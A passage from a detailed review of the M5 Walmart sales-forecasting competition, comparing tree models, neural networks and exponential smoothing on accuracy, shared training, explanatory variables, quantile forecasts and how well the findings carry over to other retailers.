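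The five entries differ in ways that should make averaging work. They include recursive networks, trees that use past sales and trees that don't. Their individual scores average 0.538. Averaging the forecasts cancelled enough error to bring the combined score about 5% below that, and below the best single entry's score.

The organisers could choose these five only after seeing the test results. Daniela A finished 28th, with one of the worst scores in the top 50 at level 9, and was included because it forecast the company total very well in one month. Before the test, no one had a reason to pick that entry over dozens of others. The gain over Im is also small (0.010). In Ma and Fildes's rerun, the score of Im's method changed by more than 0.1 from one month to the next.

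Combining the five entries would also take a lot of computing. Three of them used 220 tree models, 50 tree models and 43 neural networks, respectively. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that a company might be able to drop the weakest models without losing accuracy, and might even gain some, but they did not test this.

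## Whether the gain came from the type of model, shared training or extra data

Averaging does not explain the whole margin over exponential smoothing, because each of the six kinds of model in Im's entry beat ES_bu on its own in the test month. Unlike ES_bu, those models were trees, were each trained on hundreds or thousands of series, and used prices, events and SNAP days as inputs. Jeon and Seong's networks also differed from ES_bu in type of model, shared training and extra data. A retailer that can make only one of these changes would want to know which brought the gain, but the ranking doesn't show that.

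Makridakis and colleagues credit much of the winner's gain over Croston's method to seasonality and explanatory variables, and think the rest probably came from shared training and the models' nonlinear form. Their benchmarks allow a rough check, because some pairs differ mainly in one respect. Each cell gives the score before and after that change.

| Change | Level 1 (company) | Level 12 (product and store) | All levels |
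|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly pattern and trend: simple exponential smoothing to ES_bu | 0.921 → 0.426 | 0.932 → 0.915 | 0.969 → 0.671 |
| Events and SNAP days: top-down exponential smoothing | 0.470 → 0.350 | 0.915 → 0.917 | 0.720 → 0.679 |
| Events and SNAP days: top-down ARIMA | 0.615 → 0.374 | 0.910 → 0.912 | 0.796 → 0.691 |
| Shared training: small neural network | 0.892 → 0.882 | 0.943 → 0.920 | 0.977 → 0.961 |
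| Shared training: random forest | 0.960 → 1.062 | 0.940 → 0.932 | 1.010 → 1.065 |

Adding data on events and SNAP days made forecasts of the company's total sales much more accurate but did not help with single products. Shared training helped a little with single products but made the random forest 11% worse at the company level.

### Why one model can stand in for thousands

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that a single model for many series, such as the 30,490 in M5, need not be more restrictive than a local method, which fits a separate model to each series. For any local method, there is a single function that takes in a series' history and returns the same forecast.

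The proof considers two cases. If two products have different histories, the single function can return a different forecast for each. If their histories are identical, a local method fits the same model to both and gives them the same forecast, so the single function never needs to return two forecasts for the same history.

This proves only that such a function exists. It could be a lookup table that lists a forecast for each of the 30,490 histories, and training isn't guaranteed to find a function that works on new data.

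The proof also requires the function to use the whole history. Suppose two products both sold 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 units last week, but one usually sells 5 a day and has been short of stock. A global model that uses only the last seven days must give them the same forecast, while separate models fitted to the full histories can give different ones. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that global models need to use more past observations than local ones.

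The guarantee also fails if the model's inputs leave out a series' own past. Their example is a model that predicts sales of both ice cream and umbrellas from temperature alone. Anderer's trees had no past sales as input either, but they had the product's identity.

### Why sharing should help more as series are added

The other half of the argument concerns overfitting. Let $E_{\text{in}}$ be a method's average error on the data used to fit it and $E_{\text{out}}$ its expected error on new data, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For $K$ independent series with $N$ effective observations each, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

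$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{C+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log|\mathcal{H}_i|, \qquad C_{\text{global}}=\log|\mathcal{J}|$$

Here $|\mathcal{H}_i|$ is the number of functions the local method could choose for series $i$, and $|\mathcal{J}|$ is the number the global method could choose for all the series. Adding series raises $C_{\text{local}}$ in proportion to $K$, so the local method's penalty for overfitting stays about the same. $C_{\text{global}}$ does not change, so the global method's penalty shrinks.

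If exponential smoothing uses ten numbers per series, each stored as one of about $2^{64}$ possible values, then $\log|\mathcal{H}_i|$ is about 444. With 1,500 observations per series, the penalty is about 0.38, however many series there are. A global model with 10,000 parameters trained on all 30,490 series has a penalty of about 0.07. It would need 304,900 parameters, ten for each series, to match the penalty of exponential smoothing. In this sense, 30,490 simple models are together more complex than one fairly large neural network.

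The bound describes the worst case and is far too loose to predict error, so it is useful only for comparison. It also assumes that the series are independent, but M5 products share weekends, holidays and weather. In the extreme case, 30,490 identical series would contain no more information than one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that strong dependence removes the guarantee.

Makridakis and colleagues, by contrast, think shared training worked well in M5 because the series were aligned and highly correlated. Both views can be partly right, because products that respond to a Saturday in the same way are easier to describe with one model, but products whose random fluctuations coincide add less information.

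Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear formula with 25 coefficients to 617 monthly series from M1. It was more accurate than local exponential smoothing and local ARIMA, which needed about 1,600 parameters for the same series. The local methods usually fitted past data more closely but lost more accuracy on new data, as the theory predicts. Splitting the series at random into ten groups, with one linear model for each, improved accuracy on most of the data sets. A single linear formula was probably too simple for all the series, since random grouping doesn't put similar series together.

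Shared training did not always give lower errors than fitting a separate model to each series. On the M4 series, pooled across all frequencies, a global linear model with 12 past values as inputs had a scaled error of 0.928 for one-step-ahead forecasts, against 0.762 for local ARIMA. A global network with the same inputs reached 0.815. Its error was slightly lower than ARIMA's, at 0.760, only when it also received the frequency and other descriptions of each series.

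### Shared training in the M5 benchmarks

The organisers' tests of sharing are too weak to confirm or refute this theory. The separate networks, one per series, had about 450 weights each and nearly 14 million in total, while the shared network was only slightly larger than one of them. It therefore used almost none of the extra complexity that the theory allows. Both versions also looked back 14 days, although a global model should look back further than a local one.

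This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of shared training, because the shared versions had two extra inputs and were trained on only three stretches of each series. The same is true of the random forests.

Shared training improved the random forest by about 1% at each of levels 10, 11 and 12, but made it worse at levels 1 to 9. Errors common to many products would produce this pattern, and a single shared model is more likely to make such errors than separate forests are.

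Ma and Fildes's tests provide better evidence on trees. They found that one model for all series was only about 1% more accurate for single products than models for smaller groups. But even the smallest department in one store has 149 products, so all of their models shared data, and the tests don't compare shared training with a separate model for each series. The competition ranking doesn't provide that comparison either. Makridakis and colleagues write that essentially all of the top 50 trained across series, although they had descriptions of only 17, and no entry known to be purely local came near the top.

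Two later studies suggest that shared training alone brings modest gains at product level. Petropoulos and colleagues ran a simplified copy of Im's trees, apparently without prices, and it did no better than local exponential smoothing over a year. In the 2026 comparison of networks, TiDE beat five local methods on the M5 series without using prices or events, but TiDE is a neural network as well as a global model, so its gain may not come only from shared training.

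### Events, food assistance and the weekly pattern

The effect of explanatory variables is easier to isolate, because the organisers ran the same top-down methods with and without them. Adding them improved exponential smoothing by 6% and ARIMA by 13%. The gain for exponential smoothing was 25.5% at level 1 and 2.7% at level 9, and there was none at the product levels.

These figures probably understate what extra data can do. The organisers added two variables. One counts how many of the three states accept SNAP purchases that day, and the other marks whether the day has a special event, so the Super Bowl and Orthodox Easter have the same estimated effect. Both methods are top-down, so a SNAP day raises the forecast for a board game by the same percentage as the forecast for bread. Neither method used prices.

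Even so, ES_bu scored better overall without any of this information, at 0.671 against 0.679 for exponential smoothing with the two variables and 0.691 for ARIMA. It was worse for the company, state and category totals but better at the other nine levels.

Nobody tested a bottom-up method with explanatory variables. If one improved on ES_bu by the same 6% to 13%, it would score between about 0.58 and 0.63, closing between a quarter and three fifths of the gap to the winner without using trees or shared training. This range is rough, because a method that starts with a larger error, as ARIMA did, has more room to improve.

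The weekly pattern matters more than any of these changes. Simple exponential smoothing and ES_bu are both local and bottom-up, and neither uses explanatory variables. ES_bu can also follow a weekly pattern and a trend, and its error is 31% lower than that of simple exponential smoothing. The same ability explains much of its lead over Croston's method, which is 53% at level 1 and 1% at level 12. ES_bu achieves about two thirds of the winner's advantage over Croston's method. Comparing machine learning with a method that ignores the day of the week therefore mostly measures the benefit of modelling the weekly pattern.

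### Trees against statistical methods

ES_bu would be a weak yardstick if adding up product forecasts were a poor way to use a statistical method. *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues, 2023) tested LightGBM and several statistical methods on the M5 data with different ways of making forecasts add up (reconciliation). It reports the statistical methods with minimum trace reconciliation and found that other reconciliation methods gave similar results.

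The researchers either trained LightGBM on the product-store series and summed its forecasts (bottom-up), trained a separate model for each of the twelve levels, or trained one model on the series of all levels. The last two approaches needed reconciliation. They also designed a training loss that counts errors in store, department and company totals as well as on single products. The table gives the root mean squared error over all 42,840 series, in units sold.

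| Method | How the forecasts add up | Error |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, loss that includes totals | bottom-up | 19.5 |
| LightGBM, squared error | bottom-up | 22.4 |
| LightGBM, one model per level | minimum trace | 25.8 |
| LightGBM, one model for all levels | minimum trace | 29.1 |
| Exponential smoothing | minimum trace | 36.5 |
| ARIMA | minimum trace | 39.9 |

The plain bottom-up LightGBM had 39% lower error than exponential smoothing. The error measure is unscaled, so large series dominate it. Based on the figures for each level, the company total alone produces about a fifth of the squared error, and the 30,490 product-store series together produce less than 1%. The result therefore agrees with M5, where the winning trees also gained most at the upper levels.

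The results for mean absolute error are less clear. Sprangers and colleagues report 1.63 for exponential smoothing and 2.10 to 2.20 for these bottom-up LightGBM models, which would make smoothing more than a fifth better. But the same comparison also lists smoothing as 7% worse than the LightGBM baseline. These results can't both describe the same errors, so the study doesn't establish which method has the lower absolute error.

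The researchers conclude that a more complex model greatly improves forecasts on this kind of data. But their LightGBM models had prices, events, SNAP days, weekdays and sales from up to a year earlier, and 100 rounds of automatic tuning. They list no such inputs for the statistical methods, which they fitted to each series separately. The study therefore changes the type of model, shared training and extra data together, as the contest did. Its clearest contribution is showing that reconciliation does not make the statistical methods competitive with LightGBM.

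The study includes a useful test of shared training. A separate LightGBM model for the company total has only one series to learn from, about 1,000 days long. Its error on that total was 3,339 units, against 2,086 from adding up the forecasts of the shared product model. Both were tree models with the same kinds of inputs. Trees seem to need a great deal of data, and a single series of daily sales does not provide enough, even if it is smooth.

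Another pair of results shows that tuning can matter more than the choice of model. Sprangers and colleagues trained LightGBM with the Tweedie loss and changed only the error measure used to choose its settings and number of trees. The forecast error was 21.5 when they used squared error, but 53.3 when they used the Tweedie loss, which was much worse than exponential smoothing.

### The same inputs in different models

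To isolate the effect of model type, researchers have to train different models on the same series with the same inputs. Long and colleagues came close to this with data from their Indonesian online retailer. They gave LightGBM and a pooled linear regression only the last 100 days of sales. Both models forecast sales for groups of similar products, and each group's forecast was split among its products by their past shares. The table gives the average quantile loss for the 10% and 90% quantiles under the same distribution, and lower scores are better. The last column uses only the quantiles of each product's past sales, without a model.

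| Type of series | Pooled linear regression | Best of 14 LightGBM versions | Past quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.2140 | 0.2132 | 0.2293 |
| Erratic | 0.2252 | 0.2228 | 0.2378 |
| Lumpy | 0.2115 | 0.2140 | 0.2192 |
| Intermittent | 0.1741 | 0.1771 | 0.1801 |

The linear regression beat every version of LightGBM on the lumpy and intermittent series and came within about 1% of the best version on the others, even though choosing the best of 14 versions after seeing the results favours LightGBM. Changing the loss function and the level at which the models were trained mattered more. LightGBM models trained directly on single products, with a separate model for each quantile, were about 8% better than the linear regression on smooth and erratic series.

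Montero-Manso and Hyndman ran a similar test on 1,428 monthly series from M3. They compared a linear model, polynomials, a neural network and boosted trees, all global and all using only past values. The network did best, and the trees did worse than the linear model. The trees had default settings, and the researchers warn against judging trees by this result. They note that boosted trees have done particularly well in contests with external information.

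Both tests suggest that trees have little advantage when past values are the only inputs. Their strength in M5 may therefore come from combining prices, events and weekdays with sales history. This is an inference from other data, since nobody has run the same comparison on the M5 data with the winners' inputs.

### An experiment that would separate them

Every comparison between a leading M5 entry and a statistical benchmark mixes the effects of model type, shared training, explanatory variables, loss function, averaging of several models and amount of tuning. The benchmarks isolate the effect of the weekly pattern fairly well and of the two simple explanatory variables reasonably well, but they provide little evidence about shared training and almost none about how tree-based models compare with neural networks.

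An experiment on the M5 data could test all twelve combinations of three model types (boosted trees, a neural network and a linear model), two ways of training (one model per series or one for all) and two sets of inputs (past sales and weekdays, with or without prices, events and SNAP days). Training a separate network for each of the 30,490 series is feasible, since the organisers trained ten per series.

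All twelve should use the same loss, and the Tweedie loss would suit them because all three model types can minimise it. They should also share one rule for when to stop training, since that rule mattered so much in the LightGBM tests. Each should get the same amount of tuning, measured in both trials and computing time, because a trial with a network usually takes longer. Otherwise, the experiment would partly measure which software has the best default settings. Researchers at Amazon attribute much of the trees' success to such settings.

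Giving every model the same inputs is harder to do fairly, because trees benefit from precomputed averages and networks need scaled inputs. The fairest solution is to give every model the sales history and the averages, both scaled by each product's usual sales.

The gain may not divide neatly among model type, shared training and extra data. Suppose, with invented scores where lower is better, that a linear model scores 0.66 from past sales and 0.64 with the extra data, while trees score 0.66 and 0.55. Switching to trees alone gains nothing and adding the data alone gains 0.02, but doing both gains 0.11, of which 0.09 comes from combining the two.

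The value of extra data probably also depends on shared training. A yearly event occurs only five or six times in the M5 history, which is too few to estimate its effect on one slow-selling product. A shared model can estimate the effect from more than 100,000 examples. Event data may therefore help a shared model much more than a local one.

The experiment would also need more than one test month. In the five windows that Ma and Fildes tested, the gap between Im's models and Ma and Fildes's middle-out trees had a standard deviation of about 0.05. Testing thirteen windows, which cover a year, would reduce the standard error of the average gap to about 0.014. That would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03 or 0.04, about a quarter of the winner's margin over ES_bu, but not the 0.008 difference between first and second place.

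## Whether the ranking holds when uncertainty must be forecast

Most of the comparisons so far concern forecasts of average sales, but a store can't decide how much to stock from an average alone. A shop that stocks 2 units of a product that sells 2 a day on average will often run out. How many more it should hold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a missed sale loses $1.80 and an unsold unit costs $0.20, another unit is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is above 0.20/2.00, or 10%. The shop should therefore stock up to the 0.9 quantile of demand. In general, the right quantile is

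$$u=\frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{short}}+c_{\text{over}}}$$

where $c_{\text{short}}$ is the cost of being one unit short and $c_{\text{over}}$ the cost of one unit too many. The quantile loss weights misses on either side of the forecast in the same proportions. Vermorel, in *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*, a lecture for the supply-chain software company Lokad, argues that the costs of a supply chain lie mostly at the extremes. Unexpectedly high demand empties shelves, and unexpectedly low demand leaves stock that the retailer has to write off.

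### Results against the best benchmark

The uncertainty track of M5 attracted 909 teams, about a sixth as many as the accuracy track. In *The M5 uncertainty competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) explain that the track's nine quantiles were enough to describe the whole distribution of future sales. A. David Lainder and Russell Wolfinger, competing as Everyday Low SPLices, won with a weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) of 0.154. GoodsForecast came second with 0.159, and a team from Lokad came sixth with 0.162.

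ARIMA was the best benchmark. De Rezende and colleagues, the Lokad team, report their score at every level and their percentage improvement over ARIMA, which together give ARIMA's approximate scores.

| Level | Lokad | ARIMA (approximate) | Lokad's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 company | 0.081 | 0.159 | 49% |
| 2 state | 0.097 | 0.147 | 34% |
| 3 store | 0.119 | 0.163 | 27% |
| 4 category | 0.102 | 0.148 | 31% |
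| 5 department | 0.121 | 0.168 | 28% |
| 6 state and category | 0.120 | 0.169 | 29% |
| 7 state and department | 0.142 | 0.203 | 30% |
| 8 store and category | 0.141 | 0.178 | 21% |
| 9 store and department | 0.175 | 0.201 | 13% |
| 10 product | 0.304 | 0.323 | 6% |
| 11 product and state | 0.274 | 0.298 | 8% |
| 12 product and store | 0.264 | 0.303 | 13% |
| All levels | 0.162 | 0.205 | 21% |

The winners' score of 0.154 is about 25% better than ARIMA's, a margin close to Im's 22.4% over ES_bu in the accuracy track. Most of Lokad's gain also came from the upper levels, but levels 10 to 12 accounted for about 16% of it, compared with 7% of Im's. At level 12, Lokad improved on the benchmark by 13% and Im by 3.4%.

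ARIMA was a reasonable benchmark for single products even though its assumption about errors was wrong, so a weak benchmark probably does not explain the larger gain at level 12. Kolassa objects that the organisers' benchmarks assume normally distributed errors, which can produce fractional or even negative quantiles for products that sell in whole units. He tested alternatives designed for counts, and the best of them used the quantiles of each product's past sales on the same weekday. It scored 0.310 at level 12, slightly worse than ARIMA. Kolassa suspects that following changes in the level of sales matters more than forecasting in whole numbers.

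The score also gives little weight to the upper quantiles that many stores would use. The five quantiles from 0.165 to 0.835 account for 89% of Lokad's total loss, while the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles together account for only 5%, so a team could forecast the upper tail badly and still rank high.

Better tail forecasts may not change many orders either. Kolassa calculated 0.975 quantiles with six simple methods and found that 88% to 97% of the quantiles were no higher than 12 units, depending on the method. Twelve was the most common pack size at the European retailer he studied.

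### Training trees on the quantile loss

A team can train a separate tree model for each quantile by replacing the Tweedie loss with the quantile loss. In a leaf of 200 rows, this loss is lowest when 5 rows lie above the forecast for $u=0.975$ and only 1 lies above it for $u=0.995$. Forecasts of extreme quantiles therefore depend on a few unusual days, so the leaves have to be large.

The winners used boosted trees, but Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees*, credit their results to parameter tuning, cross-validation and augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples. A company blog post by Lokad describes the winning models as "range-augmented", presumably meaning that the copies covered a wider range of sales. This would help because trees can't forecast beyond the values they have seen. Lokad also reports that the winners used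 no price data, unlike the leading teams in the accuracy track.

### Spreading out a point forecast

The third-placed team multiplied a point forecast by a fixed factor for each quantile. Ioannis Nasios and Konstantinos Vogklis describe the method in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*.

Their point forecast combined four groups of recursive models with about 80 inputs:

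- ten LightGBM models, one for each store, with a weight of 58%
- one LightGBM model for all stores, with 17%
- an average of 15 feed-forward networks trained on the last 476 days, with 17%
- another feed-forward network trained on all the data, with 8%

The team combined the forecasts with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each forecast to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, forecasts of 1 and 4 give 2, whereas an ordinary average gives 2.5. For the last of the 28 days, the team left out the 15 networks because their forecasts showed an implausible jump in sales.

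The parts and the blend have the following WRMSSE scores on three past windows. These scores measure point forecasts. The team used the blend as its median in the uncertainty track.

| Model | 25 April–22 May 2016 | 28 March–24 April 2016 | 25 May–21 June 2015 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, one per store | 0.474 | 0.641 | 0.652 | 0.589 |
| LightGBM, all stores | 0.470 | 0.671 | 0.661 | 0.602 |
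| Average of 15 networks | 0.715 | 0.577 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Single network | 0.687 | 0.631 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Blend | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.598 | 0.549 |

The networks were less accurate on average than either tree model, but adding them made the blend 7% better than its best single model. The blend beat all four of its models in two of the windows. In the most recent window, it was about 12% worse than the trees alone, so a team that relied on the latest month would have dropped the networks. Im's recursive store models also scored 0.474 in that window and did much worse in others. Blending moved Nasios and Vogklis up almost 90 places on the uncertainty leaderboard.

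They then chose the factors that gave the lowest quantile loss in the most recent window. For the company total, the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are 0.922 and 1.078 times the median. For a product in one store, they are 0.055 and 3.548 times the median.

One factor can't suit all products. A product that sells a single unit on one day in five averages 0.2 units a day, and the factor gives a 0.975 quantile of 0.71, although the true value is 1. Nasios and Vogklis therefore corrected the level-12 quantiles with each product's own history. Their final formula puts 20% of the weight on the factors and 80% on quantiles of the product's past sales, over periods from the last four weeks to the last year. This correction moved their entry into the prizes. Although the entry used trees and neural networks, its estimate of uncertainty at product-store level came mostly from simple statistics of each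 product's past sales.

They used the point forecast as the median without correcting it, although a forecast of the mean is too high to be a good median for products with many zeros.

### Lokad's statistical model

Lokad's entry assumes a distribution for each day's sales and computes the quantiles from it. De Rezende and colleagues extended exponential smoothing by adding calendar effects and replacing the normal distribution with the negative binomial.

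They estimated the calendar effects from the 70 store-department series, where patterns are easier to see than in single products. Each effect is a ratio of average sales on certain days to average sales overall. The effects cover the month, the weekday, the day of the month, SNAP days and events such as Easter and the Super Bowl. Multiplied together, they give one factor $l_t$ for each day, which applies to every product in that department and store. The rest of the model is

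$$y_t \sim \text{NB}\big(\text{mean}=z_t l_t,\ \text{variance}=(1+\theta)\,z_t l_t\big), \qquad z_{t+1}=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\alpha)\,z_t$$

Here $z_t$ is the product's level of sales without calendar effects, $\alpha$ is the smoothing weight, and $\theta$ measures how far the variance exceeds the mean. If $z_t$ is 2 and the Saturday factor is 1.5, the mean forecast for a Saturday is 3 units, and with $\theta=1$ the variance is 6. If the store then sells 6 units, that counts as 6/1.5 = 4 on an ordinary day, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the level rises to 2.2.

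For each series, the team tried a grid of values for $\alpha$, $\theta$ and the final level, and kept those that made past sales most probable. It then simulated 10,000 possible futures, much as DeepAR does, by drawing each day's sales at random and updating the level before the next day. It calculated the quantiles from these simulations.

To forecast a product's sales across the whole company (level 10) or in one state (level 11), Lokad's team added up the simulated sales of individual stores as if the stores were independent. This may explain why Lokad's gains over ARIMA were smallest at these two levels, since even a small correlation between stores widens the range of their total. For levels 1 to 9, the team fitted the same model directly to the 154 aggregated series.

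The model finished first of 909 at level 12 and sixth overall. It came third in the test that ranks methods by giving every series equal weight. This is the best result for statistical methods in M5, on a task that matters to stores.

M5 did not directly test bottom-level exponential smoothing with explanatory variables, and Lokad's model is the closest substitute. It had no trees, prices or learned interactions, yet it achieved about five-sixths of the winners' improvement over ARIMA. The calendar effects and the distribution may therefore account for much of the gain. But the model is not purely local, because products in the same department and store share calendar effects, which the team built by hand.

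De Rezende and colleagues believe that their model needs far less computing than entries with similar scores, though they give no timings. Lokad reports in a blog post that the winners needed a couple of hours on a workstation to produce forecasts, and estimates that forecasting Walmart's full range would take tens of thousands of computing hours. Lokad also thinks that a 5% lower pinball loss, about the gap between first and sixth place, would hardly affect costs. The company sells forecasting services based on simpler models, so it has an interest in both claims.

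### Whether tree objectives suit sparse sales

Ziel criticises the training objectives that most tree-based entries used. The popular Poisson objective assumes that the variance of sales equals their mean, but the variance is larger in nearly all the M5 product-store series. Poisson models fitted to these series therefore predict too few zeros.

The Tweedie objective allows a larger variance, but the tree software estimates only the mean and keeps the dispersion the same for every product, store and day, which Ziel considers unrealistic. This matters less for point forecasts, since both objectives still target the mean, than for quantiles that a team calculates from the assumed distribution.

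Ziel's alternative, GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape), has separate equations for the mean and the dispersion. He divided the products into 100 clusters, fitted linear formulas to the last two years of sales and tried seven distributions. He used past sales, weekdays, products and stores as inputs, but not prices, SNAP days or holidays. On the product-store series, the negative binomial had an 8.4% lower quantile loss than ARIMA. Choosing a distribution for each cluster increased the reduction to 10.5%, compared with about 12% for the best contest entries.

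However, the plain Poisson distribution was 8.1% better than ARIMA in the same test, almost as good as the negative binomial. The reason may be that a product's sales vary partly because its average changes:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=E[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid x])$$

Here $x$ is what the forecaster knows about the day. A product that averages 1 unit a day for half the year and 9 for the other half has a variance of 5 + 16 = 21 around an overall mean of 5, even if its sales follow a Poisson distribution every day. If a model predicts the change in the average, only the Poisson variance remains, which averages 5. Ziel's statistical criterion still selected the negative binomial in 35% of clusters and the Poisson in 1%, so the data do favour more flexible distributions, but the improvement in quantile loss was small.

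### Level sets

Amazon researchers avoided choosing a distribution. Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, propose a rule that turns any point forecaster into a quantile forecaster:

1. Train the model as usual and calculate its forecast for every row of the training data.
2. Sort the rows by forecast and group neighbouring rows until each group reaches a minimum size.
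3. For a new day, find the group whose forecasts are closest to the new forecast.
4. Use the quantiles of actual sales in that group.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.89 units, and the matching group has 200 rows. Of these, 104 had no sales, 48 had sales of one unit, 26 of two, 14 of three, 5 of four and 3 of five. The median is 0, the 0.75 quantile 1, the 0.975 quantile 4 and the 0.995 quantile 5. The quantiles are whole numbers in the right order, and the upper tail is longer than the lower one.

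Hasson and colleagues applied the rule to Im's 220 tree models and compared the result with the five best entries of the uncertainty track. They used only level 12 and a slightly different loss from the contest's.

| Quantile | Im's trees with level sets | Winner | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.724 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.747 | 0.713 | 0.766 |
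| 0.975 | 0.218 | 0.182 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.204 |
| 0.995 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| Average of all nine | 0.356 | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.354 | 0.347 | 0.361 |

With no further training, Im's models were more accurate than the second- and fifth-placed entries. Januschowski and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, cite this as evidence that tree models for point forecasts can become strong quantile forecasters. But the comparison leaves out Lokad, the best team at this level. Im's adapted models were also the worst of the six at the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles, and their loss at the 0.995 quantile was 57% higher than the winner's. DeepAR with a negative binomial distribution averaged 0.347 on the same measure and did better than Im's models at both quantiles.

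The rule assumes that rows with similar forecasts have similar uncertainty. If a milk with steady sales and a toy with erratic sales were both forecast to sell 3 units, they would get the same quantiles, which would be too far apart for the milk and too close together for the toy. The groups may also show too little spread, because models usually fit their training rows better than new days.

The rule also did badly on the car parts data, the only set of slow-moving items among six public data sets Hasson and colleagues tested. Boosted trees with level sets had a loss of 0.971 there, against 0.758 for tree models trained separately for each quantile. All these models used only past values.

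### Where the ranking changes

The overall ranking of the families is similar in the two tracks, with boosted trees first in both. The largest change is at level 12, where a neural network tied for the best score in the accuracy track and ES_bu was about 4% behind. In the uncertainty track, a form of exponential smoothing came first at that level.

Lokad led at level 12 but finished 0.008 behind the winners overall, so the winners must have gained their advantage at the other eleven levels. De Rezende and colleagues think the negative binomial suits the aggregated series less well, and note that another leading team used the Student-t distribution for levels 1 to 9. A better distribution for the aggregated series might have closed some of the gap without tree-based models.

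In *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M5 competition*, the organisers conclude that simple local methods may still be competitive for very detailed data and for the tails of the distribution. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting*, a later study on the M5 data, found that the best method depends on which quantile the forecaster needs. The uncertainty track, like the accuracy track, covered only one 28-day period, so a small gap, such as the 0.008 between first and sixth place, might not hold in another month.

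## Whether the findings hold for other retailers and other data

All the M5 sales data come from ten American Walmart stores between 2011 and 2016. Other retailers sell other products and set prices differently, so the methods could rank differently on their data. Researchers have checked this by comparing Walmart's sales with those of other chains and by studying which methods won other contests.

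### Two other grocers

Theodorou and colleagues, three of whom organised M5, compared the M5 series with daily sales from two chains that rely on promotions. One is Corporación Favorita, a South American grocer, with data from 54 stores in Ecuador. The other is a large, unnamed Greek supermarket chain. The Greek data include the first Covid lockdown, and each series counts a product's sales for a whole warehouse, not one store.

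| Data | Series | Average length in days | Smooth | Erratic | Intermittent | Lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 30,490 | 1,507 | 6.8% | 2.9% | 73.4% | 17.0% |
| Favorita | 174,654 | 1,114 | 23.1% | 20.7% | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| Greek chain | 7,248 | 748 | 10.6% | 18.1% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

The researchers first calculated 836 statistics for each series, such as the share of days without sales and the strength of the trend. Repeating this for daily, weekly and monthly sales gave 2,508 statistics. They then dropped statistics that did not differ between M5's states, stores or product groups, had little bearing on the forecasts of seven methods, or nearly duplicated others. Many of the remaining 42 describe repeating cycles and are hard to interpret.

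A program then placed every series on a flat map, with similar series close together, and the researchers divided the map into 900 squares. For two data sets $A$ and $B$, they calculated the share of $A$'s series that lie in squares where $B$ has none:

$$\frac{\sum_i n_{i,A}\,(1-I_{i,B})}{\sum_i n_{i,A}}$$

Here $n_{i,A}$ is the number of series from $A$ in square $i$, and $I_{i,B}$ is 1 if that square contains at least one series from $B$ and 0 otherwise. Only 2.48% of Favorita's series and 0.37% of the Greek chain's lie in squares without an M5 series. Theodorou and colleagues conclude that the differences are small and that the M5 findings can be relevant to various retailers.

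The measure is generous, because one M5 series is enough to cover a square that holds thousands of Favorita's. It therefore shows only that M5 contains examples of most kinds of series that the other chains have. The table shows that the proportions differ. The amounts sold vary widely in about 20% of the M5 series, 52% of Favorita's and 60% of the Greek chain's.

A different mix of steady and variable series can reverse a ranking. For example, with invented scores where lower is better, method A might score 0.90 on steady series and 1.00 on variable ones, while method B scores 0.92 and 0.94. If 20% of the series are variable, A scores better overall, at 0.920 against 0.924. If 60% are variable, B scores better, at 0.932 against 0.960.

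Theodorou and colleagues did not compare forecasting methods across the three chains, so they did not test whether the ranking holds for other retailers. They also left out prices, promotions and events. They warn that online shops and sellers of other goods, such as medicines or electronics, may have different sales patterns.

Kolassa thinks it matters most that Walmart keeps its prices low all year and runs few promotions. This makes its sales easier to forecast with exponential smoothing, and he suspects it is why so few teams beat ES_bu. At a chain with frequent promotions, exponential smoothing would miss each jump in sales and then forecast too high, so a model that uses the promotion calendar should beat it by more than in M5.

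But the calendar has to describe the promotions well enough. Kolassa gives the example of an offer that combines a discount on one product, full price on another and an app coupon for a prize draw. At one European store, the best-selling promotions for bottled water were not the ones with the largest price cuts. Promotions also weaken his argument that better forecasts rarely change an order, because a store can sell far more than one pack during a promotion.

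### Six earlier contests on Kaggle

*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reviews six contests that ran before M5. Like M5, all six used daily or weekly data and included extra information, such as holidays or store types. An earlier version of the review, *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (2020), divides the errors of the winner and the 50th-placed team by the error of the better of two naive forecasts.

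| Contest | Series to forecast | Winner's method | Winner's error | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales, 2014 | 3,331 departments in stores, weekly | exponential smoothing, ARIMA and others | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart Stormy Weather, 2015 | 255 products in stores, daily | smooth curves and a pooled regression | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann, 2015 | 1,115 stores, daily | boosted trees | 0.26 | 0.29 |
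| Wikipedia, 2017 | about 145,000 counts of page views, daily | recurrent neural networks | 0.73 | 0.82 |
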